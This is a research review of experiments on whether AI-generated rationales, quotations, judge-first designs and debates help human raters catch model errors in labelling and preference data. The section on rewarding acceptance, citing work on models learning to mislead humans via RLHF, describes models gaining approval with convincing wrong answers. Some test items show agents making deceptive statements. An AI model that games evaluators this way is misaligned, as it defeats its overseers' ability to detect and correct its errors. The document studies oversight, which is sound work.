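A pilot with 150 crowdworkers suggests that people rely more on an AI's mistakes when they see highlights only for its chosen answer than when they also see highlights for the opposite answer. For example, one beer review opened with praise and ended with criticism. A reader who saw only the opening highlighted could easily stop there and miss the ending. A rationale that points to one sentence of Response A could have the same effect on a rater.

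Earlier studies had found that explanations improve accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51.1% accurate, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. People improved by moving towards the AI's answers, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

A little algebra shows why such gains are weak evidence of checking. Take a choice between two answers, where the model is right with probability p, and suppose an explanation makes people accept the model's answer d percentage points more often, whether or not it is right. Accuracy then changes by

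p × d − (1 − p) × d = d × (2p − 1)

Suppose the model's rationales make people 10 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points, even though nobody is checking more carefully. If the model is right 40% of the time, accuracy falls by 2 points. To find out whether people are checking, researchers must look separately at the items the model gets wrong.

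### When people get the doubtful items

Labelling teams often send people the items where the model's reasons are likely to be wrong. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure in which a language model labels each item and explains its label. A second model scores the labels and explanations, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. In its summary of the work, Megagon Labs suggests that the explanations can help annotators understand and trust the model.

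Trusting the model more can make annotators less accurate, because a good scoring system concentrates the model's mistakes in their queue. Suppose the model is right on 85% of all items but on only 40% of those sent to people. By the formula above, explanations that raise acceptance by 10 points would raise accuracy by 7 points if people reviewed the whole dataset, but would lower it by 2 points on the items they actually see. A team that asks people to validate rationales only for its most uncertain preference pairs runs the same risk.

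Over-reliance is harder to detect on subjective tasks because there may be no agreed answer. *CALICO* (2026), which presents a labelling system, cites earlier evidence that model assistance can shift people's labels towards the model's suggestions on such tasks. This shift could mean that people noticed something they had missed, or that they relied on the model instead of thinking for themselves.

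A small experiment in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little sign that seeing a model's labels shifted annotators' judgement. Two annotators reviewed the model's yes-or-no labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 pieces of text and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. In a later round without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer.

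That is mildly reassuring, but two people are too few to show much about annotators in general. Raw agreement on yes-or-no labels can also be high by chance. If an emotion applies to one text in five, two annotators who assign it at random at that rate will match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²).

### Two suggested answers, each with an explanation

Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of help than the subtasks described earlier. GPT-5-mini, which could search the web and run code, wrote its two most likely answers to a question, with a brief explanation of each, and 46 raters read both before answering. The researchers collected answers to 191 questions, and the final test used 122 of them, the same low-confidence questions as in the subtask experiment.

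Individual raters were right 28.4% of the time without the suggestions and 38.3% with them. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted raters barely beat it. Most of their improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly:

| | Questions | Unassisted | With two suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |
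| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The improvement nearly disappears when the researchers take the majority answer for each question instead of scoring raters individually. Majority accuracy was 35.2% without suggestions and 38.5% with them, a difference of four questions. Voting raised the unassisted raters' accuracy by almost seven points but barely changed the assisted raters'. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, and people who have read the same two suggestions probably make more of the same ones. A team that pays three assisted raters per item may therefore get little more accuracy than it would from one.

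Raters took one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much an acceptance tells a developer. Before anyone answers, the chance that the model is right on one of these questions is about 38%. If a rater takes a suggestion, that chance rises to

0.38 × 0.77 / (0.38 × 0.77 + 0.62 × 0.61) ≈ 43%

If the rater rejects both suggestions, the chance that the model is right falls to about 26%. On average, knowing what the rater did removes only about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the model is right. This estimate is loose because a rater could accept the second suggestion when the model's main answer was wrong, but acceptance is still very weak evidence that the model is right.

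Xu and colleagues also reviewed all 191 questions to see where suggestions had helped or hurt. On 18 questions, the assisted majority found the right answer even though neither suggestion was right. On another 15, both suggestions were wrong and so was the assisted majority, although the unassisted majority was right. Eight of those 15 were about facts that raters could look up. Others involved long nested true-or-false expressions or the humour of cartoon captions. The researchers think people use suggestions as a shortcut on tedious tasks, even when they would have found the answer by working carefully.

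The assisted majority also failed to use a correct suggestion on 20 questions. In some of these cases, the correct answer was the second suggestion, and raters may have settled on the first.

Xu and colleagues allowed all raters, including the "unassisted" ones, to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. Some of the unassisted answers may therefore have been written with help from a model, which would make the two groups more alike than they appear from their labels.

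### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in July and August 2026, with 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, logic puzzles, potentially unsafe instructions to household robots, and potentially deceptive messages from AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, proposed up to three candidate answers to each item, with a short rationale for each. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't just defer to the answer it rated highest. A committee of three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

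The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, but their correction rate fell by almost half:

| | Unassisted | With candidates and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where the model is right | 76% | 84% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Committee right and model wrong, share of all items | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Committee and model both wrong, share of all items | 22.0% | 27.6% |

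The fourth row is the opportunity described earlier, the model's error rate multiplied by the correction rate. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the items, so the opportunity was 12.7% without assistance (0.347 × 0.367) and about 7.1% with it (0.347 × 0.206). With assistance, the developer loses about 220 potential corrections across the 3,957 items.

If a perfect judge chose between the committee's answer and the model's, the combined accuracy would be 78.0% with unassisted committees (65.3 + 12.7) and 72.4% with assisted ones. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would see a drop of less than one point and might decide the rationales were harmless.

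Some of the human corrections that could be lost matter for safety. In one group of household tasks, unassisted committees refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees would have accepted. On unsafe detailed plans, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers.

Doubt didn't always protect the raters. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips. It told its manager about the tips but claimed that it had not acted on them directly. The answer key calls this message "not deceptive" because it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The assisted raters read a rationale claiming that the message tried to hide the real reason for the trade. All three switched to "deceptive", with confidence of 50%, 25% and 50%, compared with 75%, 75% and 50% for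 the unassisted raters. (The key is open to argument, since the agent's denial may well have been false.)

In another item, an assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The answer key classes this as deceptive, and all three unassisted raters spotted it. The panel offered a rationale for each side, but two of the three assisted raters accepted the argument that the second message was truthful. Shi and colleagues picked these cases because assistance had changed the answers so much, which means the cases illustrate how raters go wrong but not how often.

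Assistance greatly improved accuracy on some tasks. On 58 test questions about when laws or medical guidance treat groups of people differently, assisted committees reached 69.0% accuracy, against 37.9% for unassisted committees and 84.5% for the model alone. Following the model was a good strategy on these questions because it was far better at them than the raters were.

On questions from FACTS Search, which Xu and colleagues also used, accuracy instead fell by 26.3 points with assistance. The assistant could not search the web for these questions. Unassisted committees did well on them, presumably because many raters searched, though nobody recorded whether raters used the internet. Assisted raters may have accepted an answer from the model's memory instead of searching.

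Shi and colleagues also tested a version of Xu and colleagues' subtask method, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the correction rate on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The loss therefore isn't limited to lists of candidate answers or to one model.

Combining the raters' answers with the model's afterwards doesn't recover the lost corrections. The researchers tried keeping the model's answer unless a rater was more confident than the model. This removed most of the benefit of assistance, because the combined system already used many of the model's correct answers. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, the combination was still 7.2 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unassisted ones.

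Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Some of the difference between conditions could therefore come from who took part. For the household tasks, only 11 people produced all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each, so a few careful raters could have raised the baseline.

A single unusual dataset probably doesn't explain the pattern. When the researchers scored raters individually and gave all eight datasets equal weight, candidate answers still lowered accuracy on Sonnet's mistakes by 12.6 points, with a 95% interval from 9.3 to 15.8. That interval accounts for chance in the selection of items, but not for differences between the groups of raters.

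### Why the two experiments disagree about the model's mistakes

When the model was wrong, its suggestions slightly improved raters' accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment but sharply reduced it in Shi and colleagues'. Xu's sample was small, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7, so a loss as large as the 16 points in Shi's experiment is unlikely. The results probably differ because the experiments worked differently.

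Bad suggestions could displace many more correct answers in the second experiment than in the first. Raters working alone in the first experiment were right on only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, many of which called for expert knowledge or careful logic. Unassisted committees in the second experiment were right on more than a third of the model's mistakes.

Much of the raters' apparent resistance to the model's mistakes was acceptance of a correct suggestion. Xu and colleagues counted the model as wrong on a question when its most common answer across 20 attempts was wrong, but they generated the two displayed suggestions separately, so a displayed suggestion could still be right. On these questions, raters took a suggestion in 61% of responses and were right in 22% of those. Accepted suggestions therefore supplied correct answers in about 13% of responses (0.61 × 0.22), more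 than half of the 24.6% that were correct.

Shi and colleagues' raters could also see alternatives to the model's top candidate, but these seldom helped. On the deceptive-message items where the top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the responses that chose a listed candidate picked the right one.

The model's confidence may also matter. Xu and colleagues used only questions on which the model was unsure, while the larger experiment also included confident mistakes. A confident mistake may come with a more convincing rationale, though neither experiment isolates this effect.

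Shi and colleagues' assistants had no web search, but that can explain only a small part of the gap. Unassisted committees corrected just 24 of Sonnet's errors on the 240 FACTS questions in the test set, so losing all 24 corrections would account for about a ninth of the roughly 220 that were lost.

Preference pairs seem more like the items in Shi and colleagues' experiment. An ordinary rater can form a view on most pairs, so the rater has an independent judgement that the model could displace. Each pair also has only two responses, so a rater who accepts the model's verdict when it favours the wrong one will be wrong too.

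### Choosing between two replies

The most direct evidence comes from the preference pairs in Shi and colleagues' own data. They took 800 pairs of chatbot replies from AttuneBench, a collection of conversations whose participants had recorded which reply they preferred. A rater's answer counted as correct if it matched the original participant's choice. On the 412 pairs in the test set, the results were as follows:

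| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted committees | 46.1% | 41% to 51% |
| Committees with candidates and rationales | 50.2% | 46% to 55% |
| Sonnet alone | 53.4% | 49% to 58% |

With rationales, the committees' score rose four points, or about 17 pairs, toward the model's. But all three intervals include 50%, about what guessing between two replies would score. Neither the committees nor the model clearly predicted the original participants' preferences better than chance, so the rise is poor evidence that rationales improve preference labels.

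The researchers' counts of disagreements make it possible to reconstruct how the unassisted committees' answers overlapped with Sonnet's:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 120 pairs | 70 pairs |
| Committee wrong | 100 pairs | 122 pairs |

The model and the people who had seen no rationale were both wrong on 122 pairs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that number would have been about 103, so even people who hadn't seen the model's reasons shared some of its errors. The people and the model may have had similar tastes, or lacked the same information about what the participant wanted.

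Rationales seem to have strengthened this overlap. When the model's top candidate was wrong but the right reply was also on the list, only 16% of the responses that chose a listed candidate picked the right one. Unassisted committees were right on 36% of the pairs that Sonnet got wrong (70 of 192). The comparison is rough because one figure counts individual responses and the other counts committees, and because the model's top candidate didn't always match its separate test answer.

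The raters followed the model's preference even though the interface hid it. They may have agreed with the model, or the rationales may have revealed its preference. If one reply's rationale is full of praise and the other's is grudging, a reader can tell which reply the model preferred. A team that removes the verdict from a rationale may therefore have to change its tone as well.

#### Nearly identical replies

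Some of the pairs contained two nearly identical replies. When the unassisted committee and Sonnet disagreed about one of these, the committee matched the participant 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. On the remaining pairs, Sonnet matched the participant in 75 disagreements and the committee in 28. The committee also did better than Gemini on the nearly identical pairs, by 38 to 25.

One might expect the reverse, since a model can easily spot small differences between two texts. Perhaps it spots them but misjudges which ones people care about. The evidence is fairly thin, though. If each side were equally likely to win a disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 25 would occur about one time in 20. The comparison with Gemini uses the same human answers, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

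If the pattern is real, it matters for how a team uses rationales. A model asked to justify a preference between two almost identical replies has to present a small difference as important. Its rationale can be quite convincing even though its judgement on such pairs may be worse than the rater's.

#### The question about music and hormones

In one pair, a user asks whether any studies have found harmful effects of music on hormones. Both replies contain the same four numbered points. Option A ends by asking whether these points resemble what the user saw in a movie. Option B instead adds a generic introduction and closing paragraph. The original participant preferred Option A, and so did all three unassisted raters, each with 50% confidence.

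Sonnet favoured Option B on the grounds that it had "a more complete and nuanced introduction" and that Option A's question about a movie seemed out of place without prior context. All three raters who saw this rationale chose Option B, one with 100% confidence. Gemini's subtasks also supported Option B. Gemini answered "no" to whether the user's message mentioned a movie and "yes" to whether Option A ended with an irrelevant or invented reference. The three raters who saw those subtasks also chose Option B.

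The raters had seen only part of the conversation, so their agreement with the model is not a clear case of over-reliance. Shi and colleagues left out the earlier messages, which the participant would have remembered. If the user had mentioned a movie before, Option A's question was a thoughtful link to it. Without those messages, the model's objection was reasonable, and so was accepting it.

This kind of failure would be hard to catch during validation. A rater who checked the rationale against the text on the screen would confirm that the user's message didn't mention a movie. A claim that a person had correctly verified would then support a label that the user would reject. Raters can discover the problem only if they see everything the user saw.

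The missing messages may help explain why accuracy in AttuneBench was so close to guessing, and they make it uncertain how many changed answers were mistakes. The experiment is stronger evidence that rationales moved raters towards the model's view than that they made raters' judgements worse.

#### More steps and the same conclusion

Another pair shows that more time doesn't necessarily help. A user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art. Option A discusses that particular worry and ends with a question. Option B begins with generic reassurance and then repeats the same middle and closing paragraphs. The original participant and all three unassisted raters preferred Option A.

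Gemini's subtasks were to decide which option validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and which was better overall. It chose Option B for both. It also identified the template text that the two options shared, but this didn't affect its conclusion. All three assisted raters chose Option B, taking between 57 and 347 seconds on the pair, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for the unassisted raters.

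The list of subtasks here mostly restated one preference in several forms, though such a list looks like careful deliberation. A rater who ticks off each step has agreed with the model several times without considering the pair in any other way.

### Rewarding a writer for being accepted

Nobody had trained the models in these experiments to persuade raters. A developer might well do so, because rewarding a model whenever raters accept its rationales does not require knowing the correct answers.

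A higher acceptance rate would not necessarily mean that the model in Xu and colleagues' experiment had become more accurate. Raters accepted its suggestions 77% of the time when it was right, which was on 38% of the questions, and 61% of the time when it was wrong, for an overall rate of about 67%. The overall rate would rise to 77% if the model became right on every question and raters behaved as before. It would also rise to 77% if the model stayed wrong just as often but learned to make its mistakes as acceptable to raters as its correct answers.

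A reward based only on acceptance can't distinguish better answers from better arguments, so the model will improve at whichever is easier to learn. On questions beyond the model's ability, that may be arguing. Raters' habits may also favor better arguments over better answers. For instance, the crowdworkers who judged GPT-3's explanations for Wiegreffe and colleagues were swayed more by grammar than by factual accuracy.

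Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing to people who had limited time to check them. The researchers hadn't asked the model to deceive anyone. It had learned to satisfy its evaluators, and a persuasive wrong answer did that as well as a correct one. The evaluators judged answers rather than reasons for a preference, but a model whose only task is to justify a verdict seems at least as prone to this problem.

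Shi and colleagues also warn about training on assisted judgements. If assistance leads people to repeat a model's errors, human-reviewed feedback may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. Their experiment didn't include that training step, but it suggests that a model that writes rationales could start getting approval for its mistakes before it has learned any persuasive tricks, because raters already overlook so many of them.

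A developer who knows the right answers can change the incentive by subtracting a point for each wrong suggestion a rater accepts. With Xu and colleagues' figures, the average reward starts at 0.38 × 0.77 − 0.62 × 0.61, or about −0.09. Making the mistakes as convincing as the correct answers lowers it to about −0.19, while being right every time raises it to 0.77. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the helpful prover on the same principle.

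But preference pairs often have no correct answer to check against. A writer who claims that Response B has the friendlier tone can still earn more just by arguing better.

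## Which ways of presenting reasons help raters catch a model's errors?

Even if a labelling team can't stop a model from writing false rationales, it can choose what raters see and when. It can show only the evidence and hide the model's verdict, ask raters for their own judgement before offering any help, or give reasons for both responses.

For the Pisa pair, the team could hide the verdict by showing the encyclopaedia's sentence about the tower's completion without saying that Response B is better. It could ask for a judgement first, so that the rater chooses a response before reading the rationale. Or it could give reasons for both sides, such as adding that Response A is more concise. Researchers have tested designs like these mostly on questions with a known answer, because otherwise they can't count the errors raters catch.

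### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

In a fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues thoroughly tested what to hide from raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the trusted answer. A fact-checking model then split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed on the verdict.

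The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences overall. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority vote for those 280 sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because the 280 sentences make up only 15% of the set.

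The researchers then tested whether the model could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group saw none of the model's output, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on these sentences, which is lower than the accuracy of a majority vote would be.

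| What raters saw | All 280 | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Clearly worse |
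| Verdict and confidence only | No clear change | Better | Clearly worse |
| Two full reports arguing opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown.)

Seeing the model's reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when the model was right, but did about as much harm when it was wrong. Quotations helped less, but did no measurable harm when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, so raters who saw only the sources could still reach the right one.

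The other three groups saw either the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict. They were also less accurate on the model's mistakes than unassisted raters, but the differences could be due to chance. Removing the verdict from an explanation may not hide it, since the reasoning can still reveal it. In the paper's example of the model's output, the reasoning about strawberries begins by saying that multiple sources confirm they contain vitamin C, which would make the verdict clear to most readers. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw rationales corrected fewer errors even though the interface hid which answer the model preferred.

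The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Quotations alone were the only form of assistance that significantly beat working without help (p = 0.023). If none of the nine forms had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong (1 − 0.977⁹). Quotations alone also did not significantly outperform quotations with reasoning and a verdict. By contrast, raters were less accurate when they saw the model's reasoning and verdict in cases where the model was wrong, and a drop that large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

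Warnings didn't stop raters from relying on the model's mistakes. The researchers told raters in the tutorial that the model made mistakes and that they should use its output only as far as they thought it valid, and repeated the warning in several places in the interface. In a separate test, they offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, unassisted raters did better on the sentences the model got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), but raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict relied on its mistakes as much as before.

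Every form of assistance also made raters slower. They took longest with search results alone, probably because they had the most text to read and the least guidance on what mattered.

### Help that faded with practice

Jain and colleagues repeated the quotations test with 264 people to get enough labels for a majority vote. The majority label was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Using these labels for the doubtful sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 89.3% when the labels came from unassisted raters.

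The two-point gain may not be due to assistance alone, because some of the assisted raters had already practised the task. The 89.3% comes from the first round of the study, and the 91.3% comes from a later test open to everyone who had taken part before.

A third round shows how much practice can matter. Unassisted raters from the same pool were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first round. Combining their majority labels with the model's verdicts gave 90.3%, so practice alone might account for about half of the two-point gain. (Weaker raters may also have dropped out, which would look the same as learning.)

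Quotations no longer helped these raters. The combined system's accuracy was 90.5% with quotations, almost the same as without them. Showing everything, including the reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% and the combined system's accuracy to 88.9%.

A plausible reason is that practised raters could find the evidence themselves, so the quotations helped them little. Deferring to the model would also have lowered their accuracy more. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so copying it would lower accuracy by about 14 points for a rater who is right 74% of the time, but by about 7 points for one who is right 67% of the time. A team that chooses an interface by testing it on new recruits may therefore need to retest it a few months later.

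The researchers chose the 62% confidence threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the combined system might do slightly worse on new ones.

### When an explanation is worth its mistakes

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar trade-off. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims were based on facts from Wikipedia and written by other people to be deceptive. Each worker judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which was given the same ten Wikipedia passages that some workers saw. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

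| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% | – |

(Workers who didn't see the explanation judged the same claims, so the split still applies to them.)

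Raters' overall accuracy was nearly the same with passages (73%) as with an explanation (74%), but they took well under half the time with the explanation. A team that measured only overall accuracy and speed would choose the explanation, even though raters' labels were then wrong about two-thirds of the time when the model was wrong, which is worse than guessing.

Workers who saw both the explanation and the passages still caught fewer of the model's mistakes than those who read the passages alone (43%, against 54%), even though they took as long and most said they had based their answers on the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

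Whether to hide the explanation depends on how often the model is right on the items people check. Let p be that share. If workers behaved as they did here, their accuracy would be

with an explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

Passages and the explanation lead to equally accurate labels when p is about 70%. Passages do better below that, and the explanation does better above it. The same calculation with Jain and colleagues' figures, which compare quotations alone with quotations plus reasoning and a verdict, gives about 74%. Neither figure is precise, because people might trust a model differently if it were right more or less often. But their rough agreement is encouraging, because the two studies used different models, claims and raters.

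The doubtful sentences in Jain and colleagues' study fall well below the break-even point, since the model was right on only 60.5% of them. Teams that send people only their hardest preference pairs are probably below it too. Above it, much of the explanation's advantage may come from people copying an accurate model.

### Asking for a judgement first

Raters who commit to an answer before they see the model's have at least thought about the question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested asking people to decide first, along with two other ways to make them think before they accept advice. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement that was lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour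 similarity. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or make their own choice first, which they could then revise. The researchers mainly report these three designs as one group.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Own choice first, wait or click |
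|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The extra step more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but people without the AI still did much better on those meals. Across all the meals, the step made no difference to accuracy. Because the researchers found no significant differences between the three designs, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from judging first.

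People found the designs with an extra step significantly more complex and were slightly less keen to use them, though the second difference could be chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the systems they trusted and liked least. A team that chooses an interface by asking raters which one they prefer could easily choose the one where raters miss the most errors.

The people who benefited most from the extra step were also the most annoyed by it. Participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time when they saw it immediately, and 57% of the time with the extra step. They also rated the extra step as more complex and liked it less. Among the other participants, the drop was smaller, from 50% to 37%, and could have been chance. They didn't mind the extra step.

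In preference labelling, judging first adds time that isn't apparent in the meal task, because the rater has to do the whole comparison before checking the rationale. With the invented times used earlier for the Pisa pair, that takes 16.8 minutes instead of 4.8. But the team gets an initial label that the rationale can't have influenced, even if the rater later changes their answer.

A first judgement also protects raters only if they are right and fairly confident. In the 2026 paper *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, language models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. When people had little confidence in their view, the models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Arguments for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor sign of knowledge,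 since 45% of the initial answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A rater who is confident but wrong may keep a bad first choice even when the rationale is correct.

### Reasons for both sides

A rationale for each response should make it harder to overlook a reason against the model's choice. In Si and colleagues' experiment, workers who read an explanation for each side correctly judged 56% of the claims that the ordinary explanation got wrong, compared with 35% for workers who read only the ordinary explanation. On the claims it got right, reading both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. At these rates, explaining both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time.

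The workers who read both sides had to decide which one was right, and a false side can be convincing if it is well written. One claim said that Joe Torre, a baseball manager with 2,326 wins, ranked third in history. The explanation against it correctly said that he ranked fifth. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third and cited Wikipedia. Workers said they usually chose the side that seemed stronger, and some chose the false one. In other cases GPT-3.5 failed to argue for the false side and gave the same answer in both explanations, which made the choice easy. A newer model would probably fail this way less often, so workers may lose this help.

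Jain and colleagues found a similar result in a more recent test, which gave raters one full report arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Raters did not over-rely on the model, but they were no more accurate than without help. The two reports together were twice as long as any other form of assistance, so raters may have ignored them. The model also had no training in arguing for a chosen side, and a model with that training might help more.

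In both experiments, the arguments for the two sides were written separately, with no rebuttals. People who favour debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, would say that rebuttal is the part that matters, because a false claim should do less well if an opponent can point out what is wrong with it.

#### Debates that did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) started with one argument per side in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Professional writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for the right or the wrong answer to a question, quoting short passages from the story as evidence. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it all.

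Judges who saw the selected passages were more accurate than those who had only the story. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments, but these judges were neither more nor less accurate than the others.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a written rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges came from the better-performing half of an earlier trial, had up to five minutes per judgement and could decline to answer. With the passages alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With the arguments and rebuttals added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges declined more often, and the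 arguments again made no significant difference.

#### Debates that helped

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection of stories but didn't let the judges read the story each question was about. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers. Many of the debaters came from a university debating team. They could reveal short quotations, which the program marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

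Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking with a single adviser. Debates were also about a third shorter. Single advisers quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did, so the amount of evidence doesn't explain debate's higher accuracy. But a dishonest adviser could leave out the passages that mattered, which accounted for about half of the judges' mistakes with single advisers. In a debate, the opponent had a strong incentive to quote those passages.

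The judges' scores give a less flattering picture. A judge who put probability q on the right answer and continued the session t times scored

log₂(q) − 0.05t

A judge who stopped immediately and answered 50–50 would score −1. One who was 90% sure of the right answer after two more rounds would score about −0.25, and one who was 90% sure of the wrong answer would score about −3.4. Judges averaged −0.89 after a debate and −1.24 after a session with a single adviser. Those with a single adviser were right three-quarters of the time, but on average they scored worse than if they had answered 50–50 immediately, because they took too many rounds and were too confident in some of their mistakes.

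Debate did not help when GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took the place of the human advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate between two copies of the model and 80% after talking with one copy. The model quoted about a third as much of the story as human debaters did and often repeated itself. It also argued less convincingly for wrong answers, since judges who talked with one copy were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

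In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo. At each turn they generated 16 arguments and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges, who again couldn't read the story, were right 88% of the time with a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and two possible answers. In earlier work, people who had read the story were right 89% of the time on similar questions. Readers would probably have done better here, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which all of those earlier readers had agreed.

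Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the arguments were, using models as judges. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Rewarding a lone rationale writer for being accepted encourages it to argue well for a mistake, but that reward may be less harmful, or even useful, if an equally capable opponent gets the same reward for exposing the mistake. It is unclear whether this would work with human judges over a long period of training.

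#### What the judge could not see

The experiments differ in several ways, including the skill of the advisers and how much the judge could interact with them, but the most important difference is probably what evidence the judges already had. Parrish and colleagues gave their comparison group the same quoted passages without the arguments, so they measured only the effect of the arguments, and found that they added nothing. In the experiments where debate worked, judges knew nothing about the story except what the advisers told them, so a debate gave them both evidence from each side and an argument about it.

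The main results of those experiments can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the quotations. Judges might have done almost as well with a few genuine quotations from each side and no arguments. Jain and colleagues' study gives this some support, because their raters did best with quotations and worst with opposing reports, but the task was different and the raters could look things up for themselves.

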